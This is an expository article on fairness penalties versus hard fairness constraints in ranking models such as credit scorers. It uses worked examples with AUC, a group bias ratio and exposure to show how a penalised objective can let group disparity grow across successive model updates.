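# Fairness penalties and fairness constraints in ranking: why a bias penalty may not stop group disparity from growing

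## Ranking accuracy, group disparity and what counts as a round

Many decisions about people begin with a ranked list. A bank ranks loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, a university ranks candidates for admission, and a job site ranks applicants for employers. Researchers who work on fairness in ranking study how such lists treat different groups, and how to build lists that treat the groups more alike. Two common methods are fairness penalties, which subtract a weighted measure of the difference between groups from whatever the model maximises, and fairness constraints, which rule out any model for which that difference is above a stated limit. Most models also change after launch, and a difference that was small in the first version can be large by the fifth.

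Credit scores can rank borrowers more accurately in one group than in another. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) tested a widely used American score on credit files from 2006 to 2016, defining default as a payment at least 90 days late within two years. Given one borrower who later defaulted and one who did not, the score ranked the pair correctly 73.5% of the time within the lowest-income fifth of the population and 86.7% of the time outside it.

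Economists disagree about the cause. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, attribute most of the gap to the credit files, because people with few loans and short histories leave little for any model to learn from. The gap hardly changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the groups different weight in training. A lender that accepts their explanation will want new data. Albanesi and Vamossy did get a smaller gap from ordinary credit-file data with a more flexible model, so better modelling can apparently narrow it to some extent.

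Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, describe a bank that can buy more features from a data vendor. A feature is a fact recorded for every applicant, such as work history or spending habits. The vendor that Fong and colleagues used charged $80 per 1,000 people for a core set of about 550 features, and more than $15,000 per 1,000 for everything it had. So the bank buys one feature, retrains its model, checks how well the model does in each group, and decides whether to buy another. If the bank also wants the difference between the groups never to grow during this process, it needs a way to measure that difference and a definition of what counts as a step.

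### Counting pairs

A scorer is a model that gives each person or item a number, and sorting by that number gives the ranking. In *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) point out that ranking differs from yes-or-no classification because positions in a list are relative, so each candidate's outcome depends on the outcomes of the others.

The usual measure of a scorer's accuracy in lending is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of good borrowers a lender accepts against the share of bad borrowers it accepts, as the lender moves its cut-off. The area under it has a simpler meaning, which Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, also use. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, someone who repaid) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative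 one (someone who defaulted). On real data one gets it by counting pairs. Here are six invented applicants:

| Applicant | Group | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | 90 | repaid |
| Ben | a | 80 | repaid |
| Cal | b | 70 | defaulted |
| Dee | b | 60 | repaid |
| Eli | a | 50 | defaulted |
| Fay | b | 30 | defaulted |

Three people repaid and three defaulted, so there are nine pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. Ana and Ben each outscore all three defaulters, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. Dee outscores Eli and Fay but not Cal, which gives two more. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect scorer would get 1.

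The AUC does not depend on any one cut-off, which suits a bank that charges different interest rates at different scores. Fong and colleagues add that it does not change merely because defaults become more common. But Blattner and Nelson observe that, because the AUC measures only how well a scorer orders people by risk, a scorer can have a high AUC and still overestimate everyone's risk of default.

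### The gap between groups

The group AUC is calculated the same way, but within one group only. In group a, Ana and Ben both outscore Eli, so the group AUC is 2/2 = 1. In group b, Dee outscores Fay but not Cal, so it is 1/2 = 0.5. The scorer therefore does no better than chance within group b, even though the overall AUC is 0.89.

Disparity is a general word for any measure of how differently a scorer treats or serves two groups. For group AUCs, Fong and colleagues use what can be called the bias ratio:

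bias ratio = 1 − (lower group AUC ÷ higher group AUC)

Group AUCs of 0.80 and 0.76 give a bias ratio of 1 − 0.76/0.80 = 0.05. Equal group AUCs give 0, and the six applicants above give 0.5. The credit score that Albanesi and Vamossy tested has a bias ratio of about 0.15 between the lowest-income fifth and everyone else. Their own model has group AUCs of 0.855 and 0.908, which give a bias ratio of about 0.06. It ranks both groups more accurately than the credit score does, and the improvement is larger for the lowest-income fifth.

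The bias ratio does not reflect how accurate the rankings are, since it is 0 whether both group AUCs are 0.55 or both are 0.90. A group in which nobody has defaulted yet has no pairs from which to compute an AUC. *FairPOT* (2025), a paper on balancing AUC against fairness, sets the AUC to 0 in that case, which would give the largest possible disparity in the bias ratio.

The bias ratio also leaves out comparisons between groups, so a lender that limits it does not limit disparities in those comparisons. If everyone in group a gets 15 more points, the order within each group stays the same, and so do both group AUCs. But Eli, who defaulted, now has 65 points and ranks above Dee, who repaid and has 60. Kallus and Zhou designed a measure, xAUC, for pairs like this one and tested it on a model trained on COMPAS data, which are records of criminal defendants in Florida. The group AUCs were 0.737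 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, a bias ratio of only 0.05. Yet when the model compared a white defendant who did not reoffend with a Black defendant who did, it rated the white defendant as safer in 81% of pairs. When it compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who did, it rated the Black defendant as safer in only 60%.

### Exposure

People who rank products, news stories or job candidates for others to browse often judge the result by exposure instead. Exposure is the attention an item receives because of its position. A common assumption is that position j gets attention v(j) = 1/log₂(1 + j), which is 1 for the top place, 0.63 for the second and 0.36 for the sixth. Then:

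exposure disparity = | average of v over group a's positions − average of v over group b's positions |

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give an example with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, meaning that 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find them relevant. The three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places. Their average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's 0.39, so an average difference of 0.03 in relevance has become a disparity of 0.32 in exposure. (The paper describes this as 30% less exposure for the women; measured against the men's exposure, it is closer to 45%.)

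Neither measure can replace the other. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) treats group fairness, exposure and the order within pairs as separate aspects of a fair ranking. A penalty or a constraint has the same form whichever aspect the developer picks.

### What counts as a round

A round is one revision of the model, with one scorer before it and another after it. A round can take three forms.

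Each purchase the bank makes is a round, in which it adds a feature. The bank can usually choose from several features in each round, and each possible purchase is a candidate.

Retraining keeps the same features and refits or adjusts the model on newer data. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on records from 2013. Over the next ten years, they adjusted each model when its predicted risks drifted from patients' actual outcomes, checking only the patient population as a whole. Some updates widened the gaps between Black and white patients or between women and men, some narrowed them, and some made no difference. These updates were recalibrations, and a recalibration that only shifts or stretches everyone's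 predicted risk doesn't change how patients are ranked. The study is therefore better evidence about gaps in calibration and error rates than about gaps in group AUC.

A redeployed model operates in a world that its previous version has already changed. When a bank refuses an applicant, that person builds no repayment record on the loan and may have a thinner credit file next time. Blattner and Nelson describe how unequal access to credit at one time leads to unequal credit data later. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of loop in general in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*. They found that even when the loop settles on a stable model, that model can have much larger losses for one group than for another.

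A single revision can combine these changes. If the bank buys a feature and also retrains on this year's applicants, a change in the bias ratio may come from the feature or from the applicants.

### Writing the goal down

Let A be a scorer's accuracy, for example its overall AUC, and D its disparity, for example its bias ratio. The bank can then choose among its candidates by any of these rules:

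- Penalised objective: choose the candidate with the highest A − λD.
- Level constraint: among the candidates with D ≤ ε, choose the one with the highest A.
- Non-increase constraint: among the candidates with D(after the round) ≤ D(before the round), choose the one with the highest A.

The penalty weight λ is how much accuracy the bank will give up to reduce disparity by one unit. With λ = 1, a purchase that adds 0.03 to the bias ratio must add more than 0.03 to the AUC to be better than no purchase. Some papers put a weight w on disparity and 1 − w on accuracy, which is equivalent to λ = w/(1 − w). Equal weights give λ = 1, and w = 2/3 gives λ = 2.

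Under the penalised objective, disparity has a price and no upper limit. The bank knows at what rate it trades accuracy for equality, but it does not know in advance what the bias ratio will be, or whether it will be above the last one. (Under certain conditions, a penalty with the right weight and a constraint lead to the same scorer.)

The level constraint keeps disparity at or below ε after every round, but disparity can still grow within that limit. With ε = 0.10, a bank whose disparity rises from 0.02 to 0.09 still complies. Singh and Joachims use this kind of constraint when they search for the most useful ranking among those that meet a fairness condition. One of their conditions, equal average exposure, amounts to ε = 0. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), a paper on value-weighted ranking, limits the gap between two groups' objections to an allocation to a stated tolerance.

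A paper's tolerance may be a trigger for action rather than a level constraint. In the main procedure of Fong and colleagues, when the bias ratio exceeds ε, the bank buys the feature that most helps the worse-served group. That purchase can raise the bias ratio.

Under the non-increase constraint, each round's bias ratio becomes the limit for the next round. If a round lowers the ratio from 0.05 to 0.03, the next round's limit is 0.03. The constraint sets no limit on the starting ratio, so a bank that begins at 0.15 and stays there for ten rounds complies every time. Fong and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the data are distributed, that a modified version of their procedure can always meet this constraint. They also tried a penalty for the same purpose over ten rounds.

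### Low, lower, or no higher

Suppose the bank starts with group AUCs of 0.80 and 0.76. It buys a feature under a penalty and ends up with 0.84 and 0.78. Without the penalty it would have bought a different feature and ended up with 0.88 and 0.78. Its internal ceiling for the bias ratio is 0.10. Someone who asks whether the bank has its disparity under control could mean any of these questions:

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
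|---|---|---|
| Is disparity low? | 0.07 against the ceiling of 0.10 | yes |
| Is it lower than it would have been without the penalty? | 0.07 against 0.11 | yes |
| Is it no higher than last round? | 0.07 against 0.05 | no |

The bank could truthfully say that its penalty had cut the bias ratio by more than a third. The new scorer would serve both groups better, but the worse-served group would be further behind the other than it was before the purchase. To check the ceiling, the bank only has to measure the new scorer once. To learn what the penalty did, it has to train a second model without the penalty. To compare rounds, it has to keep the old scorer.

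Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examine a comparison similar to the one between rounds. In each reporting period, they run the updated model and the original model on the same people and subtract the original model's gap from the updated model's gap. They then average the results over all periods. Because both models score the same people, a change in who applies cannot be mistaken for an effect of the update. However, they compare the updated model with the original, whereas the non-increase constraint uses the previous model as its baseline. Averaging also allows a fall in one period to cancel a rise in another.

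Ceross and Zhu also want auditors to publish each group's figures, because a gap can shrink when results for the better-served group get worse. If the bank's group AUCs went from 0.80 and 0.76 to 0.78 and 0.76, its bias ratio would fall from 0.05 to 0.03 even though neither group's AUC had improved.

Small samples distort the comparison further. In one of their calculations, the original model has no gap in true-positive rates (the share of positive cases that a model correctly identifies) and the updated model has a gap of 5 percentage points. An audit with 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period would, on average, find that the gap grew by only about 3 points. Chance differences in either direction count as a gap, so the audit would tend to show one for the original model even though it has none.

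## What a penalty asks for and what a constraint asks for

Suppose the bank trains its model only once and can choose between two scorers. Scorer P has an AUC of 0.84 and a bias ratio of 0.12. Scorer Q has an AUC of 0.80 and a bias ratio of 0.09. With a penalty weight of 1, the bank chooses P, because 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72 and 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71. With a limit of 0.10 on the bias ratio, the bank would have to choose Q even if P had an AUC of 0.95.

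Whether that is sensible depends on where the 0.10 came from. If a regulator set it, or the bank promised it to customers, then P is not a candidate. If the bank picked 0.10 because it is a round number, it would be odd to reject a much better model over a difference of 0.02. In *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) want developers to settle this before they think about algorithms. They recommend a penalty for a quantity that developers would merely like to lower, and a constraint for one that must stay on one side of a meaningful threshold.

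Hiring has a well-known threshold, the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. Menon and Williamson (2017) trace a standard fairness measure to this rule in *The cost of fairness in classification*. The bias ratio has no equally well-known threshold, but a bank that wants disparity to be no higher than it is today can use today's bias ratio as the threshold. By Ramirez and colleagues' test, that bank has a requirement and should start from a constraint.

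### When the right weight gives the same answer

In some problems, a penalty and a constraint give the same result, provided that the developer knows the right weight for the penalty. Papers on this question usually minimise error instead of maximising accuracy, so the penalised objective is error plus λ times disparity, where λ is the weight.

Imagine a model with a single dial, x, which the developer can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The error is (1 − x)² and the disparity is x², so turning the dial up makes the model more accurate and less equal. If disparity must not exceed 0.25, the best setting is x = 0.5. If the developer uses a penalty instead, the best setting is x = 1/(1 + λ):

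| Weight λ | Setting x | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

A weight of 1 gives the same answer as the constraint, and every other limit between 0 and 1 also has a matching weight. This matching weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, is also the rate at which the lowest possible error falls as the limit rises. Here the multiplier is 1, so raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers that error by about 0.01.

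Ramirez and colleagues prove that this works for convex problems. Roughly, these are problems in which the graphs of error and disparity are both bowl-shaped and any blend of two allowed settings is also allowed. At the constrained solution, a small move that lowers disparity raises error by exactly λ times as much, so the penalised total is flat there. Adding two bowls together gives another bowl, and a bowl is flat only at the bottom. The constrained solution is therefore also the lowest point of the penalised total. (The proof assumes that the solution is not at the edge of the allowed range and that a multiplier exists.)

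Menon and Williamson found a similar equivalence for yes-or-no decisions. Their classifier gives each person a probability of getting a yes. The expected loss from its mistakes and the difference between two groups' selection rates are both weighted sums of those probabilities. With a finite number of distinct applicants, minimising one such sum while limiting the other is a linear programme. Strong duality, a theorem about linear programmes, guarantees that some penalty weight gives the penalised problem the same optimal value as the constrained one, once the limit is taken into account.

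In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) restate the result for four common constraints, which limit the difference or the ratio between groups' selection rates or true-positive rates. Each constraint has an equivalent penalised problem for a suitable λ. The result covers ratios because they can be multiplied out. Requiring one rate to be at least 80% of another compares two weighted sums, just as limiting their difference does.

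The result is limited in practice because the penalized and constrained problems can have the same optimal value but different solutions. Menon and Williamson describe an extreme case in which people's features predict the outcome and the group in exactly the same way. At the penalty weight that matches the constraint, the two parts of the objective cancel and every classifier gets the same total, so optimizing that total may select a classifier that exceeds the limit.

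The theorem also covers every possible classifier, whereas a developer trains one from a limited family, such as neural networks of a certain size. Song and colleagues point out that counting errors gives a non-convex objective that jumps as the model changes, so developers usually minimise a smooth substitute. With some substitutes, the objective has no minimum if the weight is too large.

The theorem is about yes-or-no decisions, but the bank's scorer produces a ranking. Menon and Williamson left ranking measures such as AUC to future work, so a bank that limits its bias ratio cannot assume that their equivalence applies.

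### A problem that no weight solves

Outside convex problems, the right penalty weight may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues show this with the problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, where x runs from 0 to π/2 and ε is between 0 and 1. If we treat cos x as error and sin x as disparity, then as x increases, error falls from 1 to 0 and disparity rises from 0 to 1.

In the constrained problem, error falls as x increases, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. With a limit of ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6, where the error is about 0.87.

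Under a penalty, the developer minimises cos x + λ sin x instead. Between 0 and π/2, the graph of this total is an arch, and the lowest point of an arch is always at one of its ends. At x = 0 the total is 1, and at x = π/2 it is λ. So the developer gets one end or the other, depending on whether λ is above or below 1:

| Method | x | Error (cos x) | Disparity (sin x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ below 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 |
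| Penalty, λ above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constraint, ε = 0.5 | π/6 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

A weight below 1 gives the same result as no penalty, a disparity of 1, which is twice the limit of 0.5. A weight above 1 reduces the disparity to 0, which raises the error more than the limit requires. At a weight of exactly 1, disparities of 0 and 1 score equally well. A developer who tried hundreds of weights would see disparity jump from 1 to 0 and would never see 0.5.

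Using the Lagrange multiplier as the weight does not help either. For a limit of 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.58, which is below 1, so the penalised solution is x = π/2. The penalised total has zero slope at the constrained solution, as it did with the dial, but here that point has the highest total of any x, about 1.15.

### Why a weighted sum skips some solutions

A graph can show the difference between a penalty and a constraint. Each possible solution is a point, with disparity on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, so the ideal is the bottom left corner. Solutions with the same penalised total lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and the penalty's weight sets the slope. The solution with the lowest total is the last one the line touches as it moves towards the corner without changing its slope.

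For the dial, the curve of solutions sags towards the corner. A steep line touches it last near one end, a shallow line touches it last near the other, and lines with slopes in between reach the rest. In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner, so a line of any slope touches it last at an end. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a weighted sum can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope, which is the shape a string would take if pulled tight around the solutions on the side nearest the corner.

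A bank that chooses among a few trained scorers has only a few separate points, and some of them can easily lie behind the string. Suppose the bank finds a third scorer, R, with an AUC of 0.79 and a bias ratio of 0.02. Here are the penalised scores, where higher is better:

| Scorer | AUC | Bias ratio | Score, λ = 0.25 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.72 |
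| Q | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.71 |
| R | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.77 |

The penalty selects P if the weight is below 0.5 and R if it is above. It never selects Q, even though Q is the most accurate scorer within the limit of 0.10 and no other scorer beats it on both accuracy and disparity. Applying the limit as a constraint needs no special algorithm when the list of candidates is short, because the bank can find Q by crossing out P and taking the more accurate of the other two.

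R has far less disparity than Q and only 0.01 less AUC, so it is the better choice for a bank that is willing to trade accuracy for lower disparity. In that case the penalty has worked as intended. But if the bank only needs to keep disparity below 0.10, choosing R would give up accuracy for a reduction it doesn't need.

The same thing can happen with larger models. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2020) reviewed methods that make a classifier fairer during training and concluded that almost all of them minimise error plus a weighted measure of unfairness. These methods can therefore miss some of the best trade-offs, and may find only solutions that strongly favour either accuracy or fairness. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) study decisions such as which customers an insurer should label high-risk. They point out that the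 set of policies a developer can choose from is typically non-convex, so weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs here too.

Both groups of researchers combine the goals differently. Wei and Niethammer measure how far a model falls short of the best achievable value on each goal, multiply each shortfall by a weight, and minimise the larger result. With suitable weights, this method, called Chebyshev scalarisation, can reach every trade-off that no other solution beats. In the bank's case, P has the best AUC and R the lowest bias ratio, so Q falls short by 0.04 on AUC and 0.07 on bias ratio. With a weight of two-thirds on accuracy and one-third on disparity, Q's larger weighted shortfall is 0.027, compared with 0.033 for both P and R, so this method selects Q. But the bank still had to find a weight that works, and the calculation doesn't use the number 0.10.

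It is hard to say how often a trained model has this problem. Ramirez and colleagues note that a developer can't tell whether the curve bulges the wrong way near the limit without knowing the curve there, which requires solving the constrained problem.

### Drawing a solution at random

Choosing between two solutions at random can fill the gaps between them. In the cosine example, suppose the developer tosses a coin and uses x = 0 for heads and x = π/2 for tails. Average disparity and average error are then both 0.5. This meets the disparity limit on average, with much less error than the 0.87 of the best single solution. Mixing two solutions gives averages on the straight line between them, and where the curve bulges away from the corner, that line is closer to the corner than the curve is.

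This is also why Menon and Williamson get a convex trade-off. If we use the best classifier for one limit half the time and the best classifier for another limit the other half, the mixture's average error is halfway between theirs, and it meets a limit halfway between theirs. The best classifier for that middle limit must have an error at least as low. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove the same for a broad class of disparity measures, and conclude that each further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by more than the last.

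*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) gives a method for training a classifier under fairness constraints. The method solves a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes count more than others. It then combines the solutions into a randomised classifier with the lowest error on the training data among those that meet the constraints.

Menon and Williamson show that, for a given weight, the best classifier gives a definite yes or no to everyone except people who fall exactly on the decision boundary. With finely graded features, there may be hardly any such people, so very little randomness may be enough. When features take only a few values, many people can fall on the boundary, and Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal classifier may then have to randomise among them.

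Choosing between scorers at random has larger drawbacks for the bank. To meet a limit of 0.10 on average, it could use P with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.2. Its average AUC would be 0.83, against 0.80 for Q. But P has a bias ratio of 0.12, so if the limit applies to the scorer in use, the bank would break it four times out of five. The bank would also have to draw one scorer for a whole batch of applicants. If it drew separately for each person, it would be comparing scores from P with scores from R, and the averages would no longer hold.

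Applicants may also object to the lottery, since two people with identical files could get different answers. Wei and Niethammer observe that a completely random classifier is perfectly fair by almost every measure, but that nobody would want its low accuracy or arbitrariness. A mixture of two good scorers is far more accurate but still partly arbitrary.

Lotteries are easier to defend when a site shows many lists to many people. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) describes five male job candidates with relevance 0.89 and five female candidates with relevance 0.88. Sorting by relevance always puts the men in the top five places. On the usual assumption about attention, the men's average exposure is 0.59 and the women's is 0.32. If the site tosses a coin for each search to decide which group goes first, both averages become 0.45 in the long run. A candidate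 who appears in a thousand searches gets close to that average, but a loan applicant usually gets only one decision.

### Picking the weight and reading off the limit

Singh and Joachims also show how a constraint in the problem statement may become a penalty in practice. They define their goal as the most useful ranking policy whose expected disparity is at most δ. They then rewrite the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which an algorithm would normally adjust until the policy met the chosen δ. They choose a fixed λ instead, train the policy, and calculate the resulting δ afterwards.

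This is legitimate because every penalised solution solves some constrained problem. Suppose the penalty leads to a policy with a disparity of 0.07. Any more useful policy with a disparity of 0.07 or less would have a higher penalised score, so a method that finds the true optimum would have chosen it instead. The policy is therefore the most useful one within a limit of 0.07. This holds even in the cosine example, where a weight below 1 solves the problem for a limit of 1 and a weight above 1 solves it for a limit of 0.

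But somebody who starts with a limit of 0.05 has to find a matching weight, which may not exist. Singh and Joachims use random rankings, which fill many of these gaps, but some can remain because their policies come from a particular kind of model, and a mixture of two such policies is not generally a policy of the same kind. Anyone judging a ranking system described as fairness-constrained can usefully ask whether its developers fixed the limit or the weight before training.

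Other researchers penalize unfairness without setting a limit on it. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, add a measure of unfairness to the training objective, such as the difference between groups in how often the system returns relevant items. On two ranking datasets, their models were much fairer on new queries, often with little or no loss of ranking quality. That is a good result for a developer who wants a fairer ranking, but it does not guarantee that the difference will stay below a required limit, such as 0.05.

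### A limit that others can check

Besides their mathematical argument, Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. If a bank says its bias ratio is at most 0.10, an auditor can test that claim, and a customer can argue that 0.10 is too high. If the bank later wants to allow 0.15, it has to change the stated number.

A bank with only a penalty can get the same result by lowering the penalty's weight, which looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap. Its developers accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and then evaluate the model on accuracy alone, so nobody reports the gap. An outsider could still measure it, but would have no stated limit to compare it with.

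Weights are also hard for outsiders to interpret. A limit of 0.10 means that the lower group AUC must be at least 90% of the higher one, but a weight of 1 can't be interpreted without knowing how the bank measures accuracy. Lenders often use the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. If the bank switched from AUC to Gini and left the weight at 1, the penalty would become half as strict.

I would put the emphasis on the missing limit more than on the penalty.

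The bank could train with a penalty, publish a limit of 0.10 and refuse to use any scorer that exceeds it. An auditor could check that limit as easily as one imposed during training. A bank that trains with a constraint but doesn't publish the limit can relax it as quietly as it could lower a penalty weight.

### The case for penalties

One of several objections that Ramirez and colleagues raise to their own position is that a penalty often describes the situation better. People may want less disparity without believing that any particular amount is unacceptable, or the measure may be a rough stand-in for what they care about. In either case, a hard limit would be more precise than anyone can justify. They accept this and limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. Menon and Williamson doubt that there is one right trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and aim only to measure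 what is lost with each choice. Wei and Niethammer suggest training a range of models, from the most accurate to the fairest, and letting a regulator or other interested party choose.

Penalties are also simple and often good enough. A developer can add one term to the objective and keep the usual training software, and moderate tuning may produce an acceptable model. Ramirez and colleagues reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement, and that finding the right weight can take many training runs. A developer who gets the disparity below the limit after two or three attempts has little reason to change methods, though a more accurate model might also have met the limit.

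The most serious practical objection is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. In deep learning, developers estimate disparity from small batches of data, so the estimates are noisy, and training may oscillate around the limit or fail to settle. Ramirez and colleagues answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and just as non-convex. That is true, but a fixed penalty weight at least doesn't change during training. Even in their cosine example, the simplest method of adjusting the weight fails, and they need a more elaborate one to reach the solution.

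They also exempt penalties that apply only to the amount by which a model exceeds the limit from their criticism. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, the developer would minimise cos x + λ × max(0, sin x − 0.5). The second term is zero as long as disparity is within the limit, so reducing disparity further does not lower the penalty. Any weight above about 1.73 then gives exactly x = π/6, which no ordinary penalty could reach. An auditor can read the limit directly from the formula.

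Neither a penalty nor a constraint guarantees anything about people outside the training data. A scorer trained with either can have a bias ratio of 0.09 on its training data and 0.12 on next month's applicants. A bank with a limit of 0.10 therefore has to measure the ratio again on applicants it left out of training, with enough of them in each group to make the measurement reliable.

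## Why a penalised choice can raise disparity from one round to the next

A candidate's penalised score is A − λB, where A is its accuracy and B its bias ratio. The formula doesn't include last round's bias ratio, so a bank can pick the candidate with the highest score and still see disparity grow.

The derivation that follows and the bank's figures are illustrative and do not come from a study. Suppose the current scorer has accuracy A₀ and bias ratio B₀, and a candidate has A₁ and B₁. The candidate scores higher than the current scorer if

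A₁ − A₀ > λ(B₁ − B₀)

Disparity can rise from B₀ to B₁ only if the gain in accuracy exceeds λ times the rise in disparity. If a candidate meets this condition and outscores the others, the bank buys it and disparity grows. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a paper on how users can rule out unwanted behaviour by learning algorithms, calls penalties "soft constraints" because they discourage violations but still allow them for a large enough improvement in the algorithm's main objective.

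Updates can improve a model for everyone and still favour one group. In the veterans' hospitals that Davis and colleagues studied, updates to the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men than for women. In later years, the updated model had a larger calibration gap than the original would have had. The update procedure did not penalise the gap, and a small penalty might not have changed its choices.

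### Three candidates

Let A be the mean of the two group AUCs, so that both groups count equally whatever their size. The bank starts with group AUCs of 0.80 and 0.76 and can buy one of three features. (These candidates are new and unrelated to the scorers P, Q and R in the previous section.)

| Option | Group AUCs | A | B | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.780 | 0.050 | 0.680 | 0.630 |
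| P | 0.95, 0.89 | 0.920 | 0.063 | 0.794 | 0.731 |
| Q | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.825 | 0.036 | 0.754 | 0.718 |
| R | 0.80, 0.795 | 0.7975 | 0.006 | 0.785 | 0.779 |

With a weight of 2, the bank buys P and its bias ratio rises from 0.050 to 0.063. With a weight of 3, it buys R, as would a method that only minimises disparity. The bank's choice switches at a weight of about 2.15, where P's accuracy advantage over R (0.1225) equals the weight times P's extra disparity (0.0569).

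No weight leads the bank to choose Q, because Q outscores P only if the weight is above about 3.46 and outscores R only if the weight is below about 0.93. But if the bank maximises accuracy among the options with a bias ratio of at most 0.05, it chooses Q.

The standard term for an option like Q is "unsupported" (*ParetoChat*, 2026). Like the Q in the previous section, it lies behind the convex envelope. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of unsupported solutions may grow exponentially with the size of a combinatorial problem. Choosing a bundle of features is a combinatorial problem, and a vendor with 550 features can sell about 151,000 different pairs. The bank cannot infer from this how many pairs resemble Q, but it has no reason to assume that they are rare.

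Many people would prefer P because it gives the worse-served group an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 under Q, and serves the other group better too. A bank that rejects P gives up accuracy for both groups to stop the gap between them from growing.

### Putting last round into the penalty

Penalising the change in disparity instead of its level does not change which candidate is chosen. A candidate's score becomes A − λ(B − 0.05), which, with a weight of 2, adds 0.10 to every score in the table and leaves the order the same.

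The result is different if the penalty applies only to increases in disparity, like the penalty on the excess in the cosine example. The score is then A − λ × max(0, B − 0.05), so only P is penalised, for its rise of 0.013. The bank buys P if the weight λ is below about 7.2 and Q if it is above, but never R.

*Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (2025) uses a penalty of this type, called a hinge penalty, in a related problem. The aim was to make an existing image model better at recognising, for example, foggy scenes without making it worse at what it already did. The hinge penalty improved the target task faster than a squared penalty did when both satisfied the constraints about equally well. With a finite weight, though, a large enough gain in accuracy can still outweigh the penalty for an increase in disparity.

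### The most that disparity can rise

The ordinary penalty does provide a guarantee over many rounds, provided that the bank can always keep its current scorer, uses the same weight in every round, and measures every scorer on the same data.

Let A(t) and B(t) be the accuracy and bias ratio after round t. The bank could have kept the previous scorer, so whatever it chose must score at least as high:

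A(t) − λB(t) ≥ A(t − 1) − λB(t − 1)

Rearranging gives a limit on the rise in that round:

λ[B(t) − B(t − 1)] ≤ A(t) − A(t − 1)

Now add up these inequalities for rounds 1 to T. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

B(T) − B(0) ≤ [A(T) − A(0)] ÷ λ

The total rise in disparity is therefore at most the total gain in accuracy divided by the weight. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a bank that starts at 0.78 can gain at most 0.22. With a weight of 2, the bias ratio can rise by at most 0.11, from 0.05 to 0.16. To get a limit of 0.01 from this formula, the bank needs a weight of at least 22. (A finer calculation gives 19, because a scorer with a bias ratio of 0.06 cannot have a mean group AUC above 0.97.)

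A weight of 22 is severe. With it, the bank would turn down a feature that raised the mean AUC by 0.10 and the bias ratio by 0.005. In the three-candidate example, the bank would buy R.

With lighter weights, small increases in disparity can add up. Suppose that, for five rounds, the best available feature adds 0.02 to accuracy and 0.009 to the bias ratio. With a weight of 2, buying the feature scores better than buying nothing in each round, because the accuracy gain of 0.02 exceeds the penalty of 0.018. After five rounds accuracy is 0.88 and the bias ratio is 0.095, nearly double its starting value. The penalty for the fifth increase is the same as for the first, because it does not depend on how much disparity has already built up.

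The formula also limits only the net rise since the start. If the bias ratio falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then returns to 0.05, the net rise is zero, although disparity grew in at least one round. The penalised score is the quantity that can never fall. (A hinge penalty that starts from the previous round's bias ratio gives a stronger result: all the increases together, with no credit for decreases, come to at most the total gain in accuracy divided by the weight.)

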